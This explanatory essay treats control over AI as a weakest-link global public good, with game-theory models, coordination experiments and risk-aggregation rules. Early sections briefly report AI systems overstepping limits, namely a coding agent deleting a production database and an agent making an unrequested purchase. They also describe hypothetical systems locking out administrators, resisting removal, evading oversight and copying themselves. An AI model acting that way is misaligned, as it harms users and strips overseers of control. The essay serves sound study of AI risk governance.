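# Loss of control over AI as a weakest-link global public good

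## What does it mean to call control over AI a global public good?

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A global public good benefits people in all or nearly all countries, whether or not they helped to provide it. A stable climate is the usual example. Since 2024, groups of scientists and policy researchers from China and the West have described control over AI as such a good. They reason that if one AI system out of control could harm the whole world, protection from it benefits every country. Economists have studied public goods since the 1950s, mainly to explain why people who want them so often fail to pay for them.

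### Degrees of losing control

The phrase "loss of control" covers very different events. To find out what writers meant by it, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They charted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun), and from the chart derived a scale with three degrees.

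- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. It already happens. A coding system wiped a company's production database although its instructions were to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery drags on because the system resists removal.
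- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. Human extinction is the main case.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded class, and four, all of them extinctions, fell into the strict class. Stix and colleagues call an event "loss of control", rather than deviation, only if it causes more than about $1.4 billion of damage. They adapted that figure from a threshold the US government had used for national-level cyberattacks.

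The scale is rougher than the chart suggests, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so the chart in effect ranks the scenarios by damage alone. It also covers only scenarios people have imagined and doesn't estimate how likely they are. But the distinction between bounded and strict loss of control matters a good deal for the idea of a global public good, because a strict loss would by definition hit every country, while a bounded one would not necessarily do so. For example, if an AI system escalated a conflict until two states bombed each other, Stix and colleagues expect that in most cases the devastation would not reach the whole world's population.

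Other definitions set different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which, read literally, includes the case of the deleted database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, requires "no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on the use of open-source intelligence to detect such events, uses the three-part scale and also includes gradual loss of control through drift and dependency.

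Experts disagree about how plausible the higher degrees of loss of control are. Casper and Mindermann report growing evidence of the component abilities, such as AI systems evading oversight and copying themselves to other machines, but judged in July 2026 that current systems could not yet bring about a full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) is more sceptical and finds the scenarios only weakly plausible. The public-good argument concerns what countries should do for one another if the danger is real, so a reader who thinks the danger is unlikely can still ask whether the argument holds.

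### Alignment, externalities and public goods

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and if it is capable enough, it may resist correction to keep doing so. Misalignment is one of several routes to loss of control. Stix and colleagues add malfunction, which could still occur even if researchers had completely solved alignment, and Casper and Mindermann add people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. A developer's care therefore includes testing, monitoring, security and the decision to hold a system back, as well as alignment methods.

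An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person or group acting. A factory that pollutes a river harms the towns downstream, and a person who gets vaccinated helps protect the neighbours. Suppose that ten countries would each lose $100 billion in some disaster, and that one of them could spend $30 billion to cut the chance of it by ten percentage points. On average, the precaution would save that country $10 billion and all ten together $100 billion. It is worth $30 billion to the group but not to the country paying for it, because $90 billion of the benefit is external.

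Public goods show this problem in its purest form. Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Combining these properties gives four kinds of good.

| | Someone can keep others out (excludable) | No one can keep others out (non-excludable) |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others (rival) | Private good: a sandwich | Common good: fish in a lake where anyone may fish |
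| One person's use leaves just as much for others (non-rival) | Club good: a film on a subscription service | Public good: street lighting |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) fills the same four cells with international examples. An oil reserve that crosses a border is a private good, a satellite network is a club good, and ocean fish stocks are a common good. Its examples of public goods are a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war. No country can be excluded from the benefits of these public goods, so each is tempted to let the others pay for them. Economists call this free riding, and when enough countries do it, the world gets less of the good than its people would willingly pay for.

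### Three things that go by the name of "the good"

Discussions of AI safety as a public good shift between treating safety as an outcome, a body of knowledge and an effort. These three belong in different cells of the table.

The outcome is that no disaster happens. When the disaster is a strict loss of control, this outcome has both properties of a public good. Kenya's escape from extinction takes nothing away from Chile's, and no alliance could secure survival for its members alone. Whether preventing a bounded loss of control is a global public good depends on how far the damage would spread. If a failure would stay inside one country's power grid, preventing it is a public good for that country and for hardly anyone outside. Blomquist and colleagues recognise that goods can be public at the level of a city, a country or a region, but they chose the global level because they expect AI's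 effects to be worldwide.

The knowledge consists of alignment methods, such as ways of training a system or checking what it has learned. Knowledge is non-rival because two developers can use the same method without either having less of it. But it is excludable as long as its owner can keep it secret or a government can block its export. An unpublished alignment method is therefore a club good, which becomes a public good when somebody publishes it. Blomquist and colleagues expect such barriers to be temporary because AI safety researchers have usually posted their papers and code openly. This expectation rests on past practice, and they also note that states might keep safety tools private to maintain a technological lead.

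Developers have a stronger motive to keep some kinds of safety work secret than others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that developers can separate work such as testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms from making systems more capable. They consider technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems to be closely tied to capability. A method that makes a system easier to steer may also make it more useful to a company or an army, a difficulty they call the "safety-capability paradox".

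Effort is the resources each developer devotes to care, such as engineers' time, computing power and weeks of delay before a release. These resources are rival because a chip running safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time. They are excludable because the developer alone decides how to use them and pays for their use. Effort is therefore a private input, and only its effect on the common risk is public. An aggregation rule determines how the separate efforts combine into one outcome. Under the weakest-link rule, for example, the smallest effort sets the level of protection for everybody.

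A government can, without contradiction, want AI to stay under control, keep its knowledge of how to control AI to itself, and leave the effort to others. The claim that "AI safety is a global public good" concerns only the outcome, and does not by itself imply anything about the knowledge or the effort.

### Who has made the claim, and in what sense

Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents that use the language of global public goods for AI. The earliest is a Chinese report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, in which the good to be shared is the ability to govern AI. In the Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that September, the good is scientific understanding. A United Nations advisory body included knowledge, standards and the capacity of poorer countries to build and use AI.

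The remaining document, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), deals most directly with loss of control. IDAIS is a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, and its third meeting took place in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which warns that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It adds that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The statement calls safety a public good because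 the harm would be global, so the good it refers to is the outcome, protection from that harm. Blomquist and colleagues also take the statement to mean that safety protocols and verification methods are themselves non-rival and non-excludable, but it does not make that claim.

The signatories wanted an international body to ensure that states adopt a common minimum set of measures, including a register of models and agreed warning signs that trigger a response. Developers would have to make a convincing case that a powerful system is safe before deploying it, and states and philanthropists would fund independent research into safety and into ways of checking one another's claims. IDAIS wanted this funding to grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels in the magazine *Noema*, printed a version that sets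 the target at a third. The signatories also called on states to cooperate on safety separately from their rivalry over capabilities. They did not propose that any state give its alignment methods to a competitor, although Hinton has claimed elsewhere that countries would share such methods.

The paper of March 2025 brings in the economics. Its sixteen authors came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI (a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore) and several other institutions. They sort safety work by how contributions add up:

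- Aggregate effort needs contributions from many parties. Their example is a set of shared standards for assessing safety, which they compare with the phasing out of the gases that damaged the ozone layer.
- Weakest-link work raises basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease surveillance has to cover every country in which an outbreak might start.
- Single best-shot work aims at a breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, which everyone could use once one team had found it.

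Blomquist and colleagues give each type of public good one paragraph and no model, and they do not say which type governs loss of control. They use the weakest-link label because unsafe development in any location could create risks for all. That reason leaves open whether the least careful developer also determines how large the danger is. They also have doubts about the public-good framing, because it might blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems, and because companies that expect to give their safety research away might do less of it.

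More recent statements make the same core claim. In the 2026 Singapore agenda, Casper and Mindermann write that malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world, and conclude that even competitors have an interest in sharing certain safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do in aviation. They have in mind research that gives little competitive edge. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) instead uses "global public good" to mean transformative AI itself, which he wants humanity to manage jointly, and treats loss of control as one of three dangers that come with it.

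### The argument in four premises

None of these documents sets out the whole case for helping a rival to be careful, but the parts are there. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Loss of control anywhere harms everyone.
2. The least careful developer sets the common risk.
3. Outsiders can raise that developer's care.
4. Doing so is worth what it costs them.

The conclusion is that states and companies should, out of self-interest, help even their rivals keep control of their AI systems. Stix and colleagues nearly state the first step of this argument when they observe that a strict loss of control could start in one country and affect every country, which gives each nation a selfish reason to care what the others do.

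The conclusion depends on every one of the premises. If the harm stays mostly where it starts, a rival's carelessness is mainly the rival's problem. If the least careful developer does not determine everyone's risk, the same money might buy more protection elsewhere. A rival may ignore the help, or may already have the methods but be unwilling to use them. Even help that works may not be worth giving, especially if it makes the rival's systems more powerful. Each premise needs different evidence, so they have to be tested separately, beginning with the economics of the weakest link.

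## How do weakest-link public goods work, and do people supply them?

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced weakest-link goods in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, an island low enough for a rising sea to flood. Each landowner decides alone how high a dike to build along their own piece of coast. Water that gets over the lowest dike floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of that dike, and building higher elsewhere adds none. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* lists other examples economists have used since, including a convoy that moves only as fast as its slowest ship and a village that one ugly building spoils.

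Before then, economists had mostly assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as donations to a charity do. The landowners' contributions on the island don't add up, which changes a selfish landowner's incentives.

### Sum, minimum, maximum and the rules between them

Let g₁, g₂ and so on be each party's contribution, and G the level of the good that everyone gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three basic rules for aggregating contributions into G with the defence of a city.

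- Under the sum rule, G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. The city has one wall, and its strength depends on the total work of the builders.
- Under the weakest-link rule, G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). The wall varies in height, and the defence is as good as its lowest point.
- Under the best-shot rule, G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Many real cases fall between the sum and the minimum. For these, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and weighting each before adding them up, with the heaviest weight on the smallest. If all the weights are one, the result is the plain sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others have zero, it is the minimum. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ for three parties would give something in between.

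Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that reaches all the way to the best-shot rule. Economists call it the constant-elasticity form:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The βs are fixed weights, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one party's contribution can replace another's. With ρ = 1 and every weight equal to one, G is the sum of the contributions. G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as ρ rises towards plus infinity. Goods with ρ below 1 are called weaker-link goods, because smaller contributions count for more than larger ones, though every contribution counts for something. When ρ is above 1, larger contributions count for more, and economists call these better-shot goods.

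Suppose one party contributes 2 units and another contributes 8, each with a weight of one half. The weights only rescale the result, so that when both parties contribute the same amount, the common level equals that amount.

| Rule | ρ | Common level from 2 and 8 | If the smaller rises to 3 | If the larger rises to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | towards minus infinity | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Weaker link | −1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
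| Sum (here halved) | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Best shot | towards plus infinity | 8 | 8 | 9 |

With ρ = −1, an extra unit from the smaller contributor raises the common level about sixteen times as much as an extra unit from the larger one. The larger contributor's extra unit still helps a little, whereas under the weakest-link rule it wouldn't help at all. With any negative ρ, as under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets nothing if anybody contributes nothing. With ρ between 0 and 1, the others can still secure some protection when one party contributes nothing.

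Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found that weaker-link and better-shot goods, which follow the intermediate rules, are prevalent among the problems that countries share. Their examples include dike building, so even the original illustration of a weakest-link good may not be a pure case. Sandler (2006) applied the rules to burden sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and found that a change of rule can profoundly change the implications for policy.

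### Two landowners and one island

In a simple example, two people, West and East, share the island, and a metre of dike costs each of them $24,000. The first metre of protection is worth $60,000 to West, and each further metre is worth $10,000 less than the one before. Each metre is worth half as much to East, who has less to lose in a flood.

If East were sure to match whatever West built, West would stop at four metres, because the fifth metre is worth $20,000 to West and costs $24,000. East would stop at two metres, because the third metre is worth only $20,000 to East. The table shows what each gains, after paying for their own dike, when both build to the same height.

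| Height of both dikes | West's net gain | East's net gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 metre | $36,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 |
| 2 metres | $62,000 | $7,000 | $69,000 |
| 3 metres | $78,000 | $3,000 | $81,000 |
| 4 metres | $84,000 | −$6,000 | $78,000 |

Suppose West and East have each built two metres of dike. If West adds a third, West pays $24,000 and the water still comes in over East's dike. If East goes down to one metre, East saves $24,000 but loses protection worth $25,000. Neither can do better by changing only their own height, so this is a Nash equilibrium. One metre each is also an equilibrium, and so is no dike at all, because a dike on one side of the island is useless without a dike on the other. Three metres each is not an equilibrium, because East would save $24,000 by giving up a metre worth $20,000. Cornes and Hartley prove that, for any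 number of parties, the only equilibria are the matched levels from zero up to the lowest level that any party prefers.

Neither side can free ride, because a dike on one coast does not protect the other coast. Whoever builds the lower dike reduces their own protection as much as the other side's.

Between two and four metres, the two landowners' interests diverge. The third metre gives West another $16,000 and costs East $4,000, although together they are best off with it. In the 1985 correction, Hirshleifer pointed out that between the parties' preferred levels, one can gain only at the other's expense. East therefore keeps the island's protection at two metres even if the landowners coordinate perfectly, unless West pays for some of East's dike.

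If both instead carry earth to a single sea wall that protects the whole island, their contributions add up. West still wants four metres and builds them. East wanted only two, already has four, and builds nothing. East ends up $90,000 better off and West $84,000. A fifth metre would cost $24,000 and be worth $30,000 to the two of them together. But it would be worth only $20,000 to West and $10,000 to East, so neither builds it, which is the standard free-rider problem.

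Under the best-shot rule, West and East could each build a complete ring around the island, at the same price per metre, and only the higher ring would count. In equilibrium, either West builds four metres or East builds two, and the other builds nothing. West wants more than two metres of protection, but it accepts East's ring because two free metres are worth $110,000 to it, while building four metres at its own expense would leave a net gain of only $84,000. Cornes and Hartley show that best-shot goods have one contributor in equilibrium, and that often more than one party could be that contributor.

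### Settling on a level, and living with the least willing

Every matched height up to two metres is an equilibrium, so the landowners have to coordinate on the same height. Both prefer two metres to one and one to none, but neither is certain what the other will build. West should build two metres if East will, but only one if East builds one.

Hirshleifer expected people to end up at the best of these equilibria, and Varian also thinks this likely. The case is strongest when the parties move in turn. If West builds first and East can see the result, West knows that East will match anything up to two metres, so West has no reason to build less. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is then the only one, whereas the others remain possible when everyone has to choose at once.

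When parties are unequal, the one with the least incentive to contribute limits the supply of a weakest-link good, however well they coordinate. In Varian's model, a team of programmers and administrators keeps a computer system running. Each member i gains vᵢ if the system works and bears a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort, so the member's expected payoff is P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Here xᵢ is the member's effort, F is the team's total effort under the sum rule or its lowest individual effort under the weakest-link rule, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. Under the sum rule, the member with the highest benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, does all the work, whereas under the weakest-link rule, the member with the lowest ratio determines the system's reliability, even in the best equilibrium.

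Varian concludes that if all members value the system equally but differ in how hard they find effort, adding members makes the system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. A larger team is more likely to include someone who finds effort very easy, and under the sum rule this person does the work for everyone. It is also more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard, and under the weakest-link rule this person limits the reliability of the whole system. If all members are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the best outcome for the team, whatever its size.

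In practice, parties may not know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) studied this case in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* and found that lowering even one player's cost of effort benefits all players. They also found that making players more alike can leave them worse off, so reducing inequality alone is not a reliable remedy.

The absence of free riding is also more fragile than the island story suggests. Cornes and Hartley considered rules that approach the minimum without reaching it. Under such a rule, only one equilibrium remains from the wide range, and it isn't the best one. Suppose each party has an income of 100 and would spend half of it on the public good if it were the only contributor. Under the exact minimum rule, the best equilibrium is 50 each, whether there are two parties or fifteen. Under a rule that is almost the minimum, the only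 equilibrium is about 33 each with two parties, 9 with ten and 6 with fifteen, and the contribution falls toward zero as the number of parties grows.

When all contributions are equal, one more unit from everybody raises the common level by one unit. Under a smooth rule with fifteen parties, each party's extra unit therefore adds only a fifteenth of a unit to the common level, but the party pays for the whole unit, which gives it a reason to contribute less. The exact minimum removes this incentive because any party that cuts its contribution by one unit lowers the common level by a whole unit. Parties can thus severely underprovide a good that is nearly but not quite weakest-link, even when they are identical and coordinate without difficulty.

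Brooks instead objects that a landowner can build an inner dike. If the island is a square and West owns half of it, West's coast is two side-lengths long, and a dike along the boundary with East adds one more. With 50% more dike, West can stay dry no matter what East does. The two landowners then have different levels of protection, which a weakest-link good doesn't allow. Neither depends on the other to stay dry, but they still have a reason to cooperate, because separate protection takes five side-lengths of dike in total and a common dike takes four. No country could protect itself this way against a strict loss of control, but a country might be able to against a bounded one.

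### Small groups manage, large groups don't

Economists began to test the theory in laboratories within a few years. Harrison and Hirshleifer compared all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987; journal version 1989). They predicted that free riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when subjects moved in turn. When subjects chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. These games had only two players, and van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used larger groups and found that group size matters a great deal.

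Their subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and afterwards the experimenters announced the lowest effort in the group. Each student's payoff for the round was:

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, and that there was ample evidence that the students understood the rules.

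The same students played several versions of the game in sequence, first in groups of 14 to 16 and then, in some sessions, in pairs.

| Version | Who played together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 10 cents a unit | 14 to 16 students | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Effort is free | The same groups | 84% began at the highest effort, and 96% reached it by the fifth round |
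| Effort costs 10 cents again | The same groups | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Effort costs 10 cents | Pairs that stayed together | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Effort costs 10 cents | Pairs that changed every round | Choices drifted with no clear trend |

The students clearly knew that the best outcome was for everyone to choose the highest effort, because nearly all of them chose it once effort was free. When the cost returned, they went back to the lowest effort even faster than before, so experience did not help them. But when the experimenters put the students in fixed pairs with the same payoffs, most pairs reached the highest effort.

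Much of the difference between pairs and larger groups comes from the odds that everyone else will go along. Raising effort by one unit costs a student 10 cents and brings in 20 cents only if everyone else has chosen at least the higher level, so on average it pays only if the chance of that is more than half. In a pair, the student needs to think it more likely than not that one other person will go along. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, the student has to be about 95% sure of each of the 14 others, because 0.95^14 is about a half. A student who is 90% sure of each should expect all 14 to go along only 23% of the time, and so should hold back.

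Once play begins, the minimum rule makes a fall in effort hard to reverse. Crawford illustrates this with a simpler game in which people choose between an effort of 1, which always earns 1, and an effort of 2, which earns 2 if everyone in the group chooses 2 and nothing otherwise. If people from a large population meet in random pairs, the higher effort earns more on average as long as more than half of the population chooses it. A few people who cautiously choose 1 do little damage, and those who notice that they are earning less have a reason to switch. If the whole population plays as one group, a single person choosing 1 means that everyone who chose 2 earns nothing, so the others do better by switching to 1.

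Related experiments by the same team support this explanation. They used groups of nine and made payoffs depend on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. The median stayed where it started instead of falling to the minimum, since one low choice barely moves it. Large groups therefore tend to collapse to low effort when any one member can lower the result for everyone, but size alone need not cause this.

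The contrast between fixed and changing pairs points to a second influence, because the group size was the same in both. A student with a permanent partner can choose 7 and accept a loss for a round or two to encourage the partner to choose a higher number. If partners change every round, the student takes the loss but someone else benefits from the encouragement. Crawford found that students appeared to choose numbers to influence later rounds only in the fixed pairs.

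Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, summarise the evidence gathered since. Pairs do well and groups of three do fairly well. In groups of four or more, effort typically falls quickly towards the minimum, though there are exceptions, such as an experiment in which the subjects had to do real work. By the arithmetic above, a member of a group of four needs to be 79% sure of each of the other three, so trust has to be high even in small groups.

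Cartwright and colleagues also tested whether a leader could raise effort. In groups of four, one player chose first and in public, and then the other three chose at the same time. Some groups reached high efforts, but most stayed low, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or was picked at random. The researchers attributed the low efforts mainly to the leaders, who often chose too low to set an example for the others.

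### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the experiments so far, every extra unit of matched effort improved the outcome by a known amount. With many dangers, people don't know how much effort is needed to prevent a disaster. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested this situation with 580 university students in Vienna, in groups of ten.

Each student in a group of ten had 20 tokens. The first ten cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the rest cost €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each student had to reach the threshold, and under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach it. Carlsson and colleagues tested each rule with a known threshold of 15 tokens, a threshold drawn at random from a narrow range around 15, and one drawn at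 random from the whole range between 10 and 20. For the sum rule, they multiplied these figures by ten.

The students played two rounds and received no information about the first between rounds. Before the second, each announced a non-binding pledge of how much they would contribute. With these pledges, the average chance of avoiding the loss was as follows.

| Threshold | Weakest-link rule | Sum rule |
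|---|---|---|
| Known | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

When everyone knew the threshold, groups did better under the weakest-link rule than when contributions were added together. Each student knew they had to contribute at least 15 tokens, and nobody could hope that others would make up for a shortfall. Of 100 students, 99 contributed at least 15 tokens, and the only group that failed was the one whose member contributed less.

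Under the weakest-link rule, an uncertain threshold hardly changed the average contribution, but it changed the spread, which mattered more because a group's success depended on its lowest contribution. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 17% of students gave fewer than 15 tokens and 5% gave nothing. If 5% of people give nothing and groups of ten are formed at random, about 40% of groups will contain at least one such person. In the experiment, 40% of groups were certain to fail because at least one member had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold. Under the sum rule, generous members could make up for low contributions from others, and the uncertainty made no statistically significant difference.

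Pledges helped under both rules, but they worked better when people knew the threshold and could see what they should pledge. Under the weakest-link rule, pledges raised the success rate from 30% to 90% when the threshold was known, but only from 2% to 15% when the range of possible thresholds was wide.

Each condition had only eight to ten groups, so a single group could shift a result by ten percentage points or more. The finding for the sum rule also conflicts with earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which an uncertain threshold cut success from 80% to 7%, and Carlsson and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. But the collapse under the weakest-link rule is too large for one unlucky group to explain, and it matches how groups of 14 to 16 behaved in Texas.

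### From students to governments

If states behave like the students in the experiments, the number of parties that have to be careful matters a great deal. Two governments that deal with each other year after year resemble the fixed pairs, which gives some reason for hope. A field in which any of fifteen companies could cause the disaster is more like the large groups, and goodwill from fourteen of them would not be enough. The better comparison for AI depends on how many developers can build a dangerous system, and that number may grow as the technology spreads.

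The small sums in the Texas game matter less than they seem to. Multiplying every payoff by a billion would leave the arithmetic unchanged, because a player would still need a better than even chance that all the others would go along. That threshold depends on the ratio of what a player gives up to the benefit if everyone cooperates. If taking care means giving up only a twentieth of what the protection is worth, a party should take the risk when it sees even a 5% chance that everyone else will do the same. In a group of 15, that means being about 81% sure of each of the others. A disaster as bad as a strict loss of control would make the ratio small for any government that took the danger seriously, so cooperation should be easier than it was in Texas. But a favourable ratio does not guarantee cooperation. In Vienna, contributing 15 tokens cost a student €2.75 after the student's own share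 of the returns, against a loss of €15, and most groups still failed when the threshold was uncertain.

Unlike the students, governments can negotiate for months, inspect one another's facilities, sign agreements and punish those who break them. The large effect of simple, unenforceable pledges in Vienna suggests that these tools could help a lot. Governments can also act in turn, so one state can publicly adopt strict rules first for others to match, although leading by example had mixed results in groups of four.

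Other differences made coordination easier in the laboratory than it would be among states. The Texas students learned the lowest effort after every round and could adjust, whereas a state may not learn how careful a foreign developer is until something goes wrong. The students all faced the same costs and benefits, so none preferred a lower common level than the others did, as East does on the island. No student gained from another's loss, either. Rival states may want to be ahead as well as safe, which would give them a reason to be careless that these experiments excluded by design.

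The experimenters also wrote the weakest-link rule into the payoffs, and every student knew the rule. No one has set such a rule for AI developers, so the laboratory evidence applies to them only to the extent that the lowest level of care among them determines the danger for everyone.

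## Does the least careful developer really set the risk for everyone?

On Hirshleifer's island, the sea rises to the same height everywhere, so a flood that stays below the lowest dike harms nobody. AI developers may not face a common test like that. If their systems fail at different times and for different reasons, a careful developer can cause a disaster that the least careful one avoided. The second premise, that the least careful developer sets the common risk, would then be wrong, though perhaps not by much.

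German engineers ran into this problem with the V-1 missile in the Second World War. According to a textbook reposted on the website Technocrazed, they first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its least reliable part. This was too optimistic, because stronger parts sometimes failed even when the weakest one worked. MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* recounts that the first ten missiles all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, and that the mathematician Robert Lusser then derived the correct law. If a machine works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. A machine with 100 parts that are each 99% reliable works about 37% of the time.

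### One example under five rules

Suppose that three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, build AI systems of similar capability. Over the next decade, Alder has a 1% chance of losing control of a system in a way that ruins everyone, Birch has a 2% chance, and Cedar, the least careful, has a 20% chance. If these risks are independent, Lusser's law applies, and the world escapes only if all three companies do:

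0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.776

The joint risk is therefore 22.4%. It falls to 12.7% if Cedar halves its risk, and to 21.6% if Alder eliminates its own.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this product rule into an economic model of competing AI labs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. The labs' hazards (the rates at which catastrophes occur) add up, which is equivalent to multiplying their chances of survival. In the main scenario, three equally fast labs have a 75% joint risk of catastrophe, which corresponds to a 37% risk at each lab. If one lab eliminated its own risk and the other two didn't change, the joint risk would still be 60%. A shared limit on research speed lowers the joint risk to 6%. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates of the real danger.

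Other rules give very different results. Under a strict minimum, the joint risk is Cedar's 20%, and Alder and Birch can't change it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out and extends a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, only the developer that finishes first can cause the disaster, so only the winner's level of care matters. Safety work slows developers down, so if they are equally capable, the least careful one wins and the joint risk is again 20%. But if Alder were far enough ahead to win despite its precautions, the joint risk would be 1%. If luck decided the race and each company had a one-in-three chance of winning, the joint risk would be 7.7%.

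In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the danger depend on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. Suppose the threshold is at 7 on a capability scale, and Alder has reached 10, Birch 8 and Cedar 5. The danger depends only on Alder's three-point lead over the threshold, so Cedar's sloppiness makes no difference. This is also a weakest-link rule, but each company's contribution is restraint, so the weakest link is the company that has pushed furthest ahead, even if it does the most safety testing.

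Under the best-shot rule, the most careful company protects everyone, so the joint risk is Alder's 1%. The table leaves out Fudenberg and Koh's rule because that rule doesn't use the companies' separate risks.

| Rule | Joint risk | If Cedar halves its risk | If Alder eliminates its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Product | 22.4% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| Race winner, with equal chances | 7.7% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
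| Best shot | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The product rule is the best starting point for a strict loss of control, because it assumes the least about how the companies affect one another. Several developers already run advanced systems at the same time, and a disaster at any one of them would be enough. The race-winner rule holds only if one company's success ends everyone else's chance of causing a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's rule holds only if systems behind the leader add no danger, and the best-shot rule holds only if a good system can stop a bad one. These conditions may turn out to be true, but each needs its own evidence.

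### What a cut in risk is worth

Preventing a failure at one company helps only if no other company would have caused a disaster anyway. Cutting Cedar's risk by one percentage point lowers the joint risk by 0.970 points, because there is a 97.0% chance that neither Alder nor Birch fails (0.99 × 0.98). The same cut at Alder lowers it by 0.784 points, because the chance that neither Birch nor Cedar fails is 78.4% (0.98 × 0.80). A cut at the most careful company is therefore 81% as effective as the same cut at the least careful one, whereas under a strict minimum it would have no effect.

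The product rule treats each developer's chance of avoiding disaster as its contribution. In the constant-elasticity formula for aggregation rules, it is the case where ρ approaches zero, which makes it a mild weaker-link rule. As long as every developer's risk is small, it behaves much like a plain sum.

The overall risk comes close to following the weakest-link rule only when one developer is almost certain to fail. In the table, Cedar's risk rises while the other two companies' risks stay the same.

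| Cedar's risk | Joint risk | Value of a point at Alder, compared with a point at Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | 81% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 51% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 1% |

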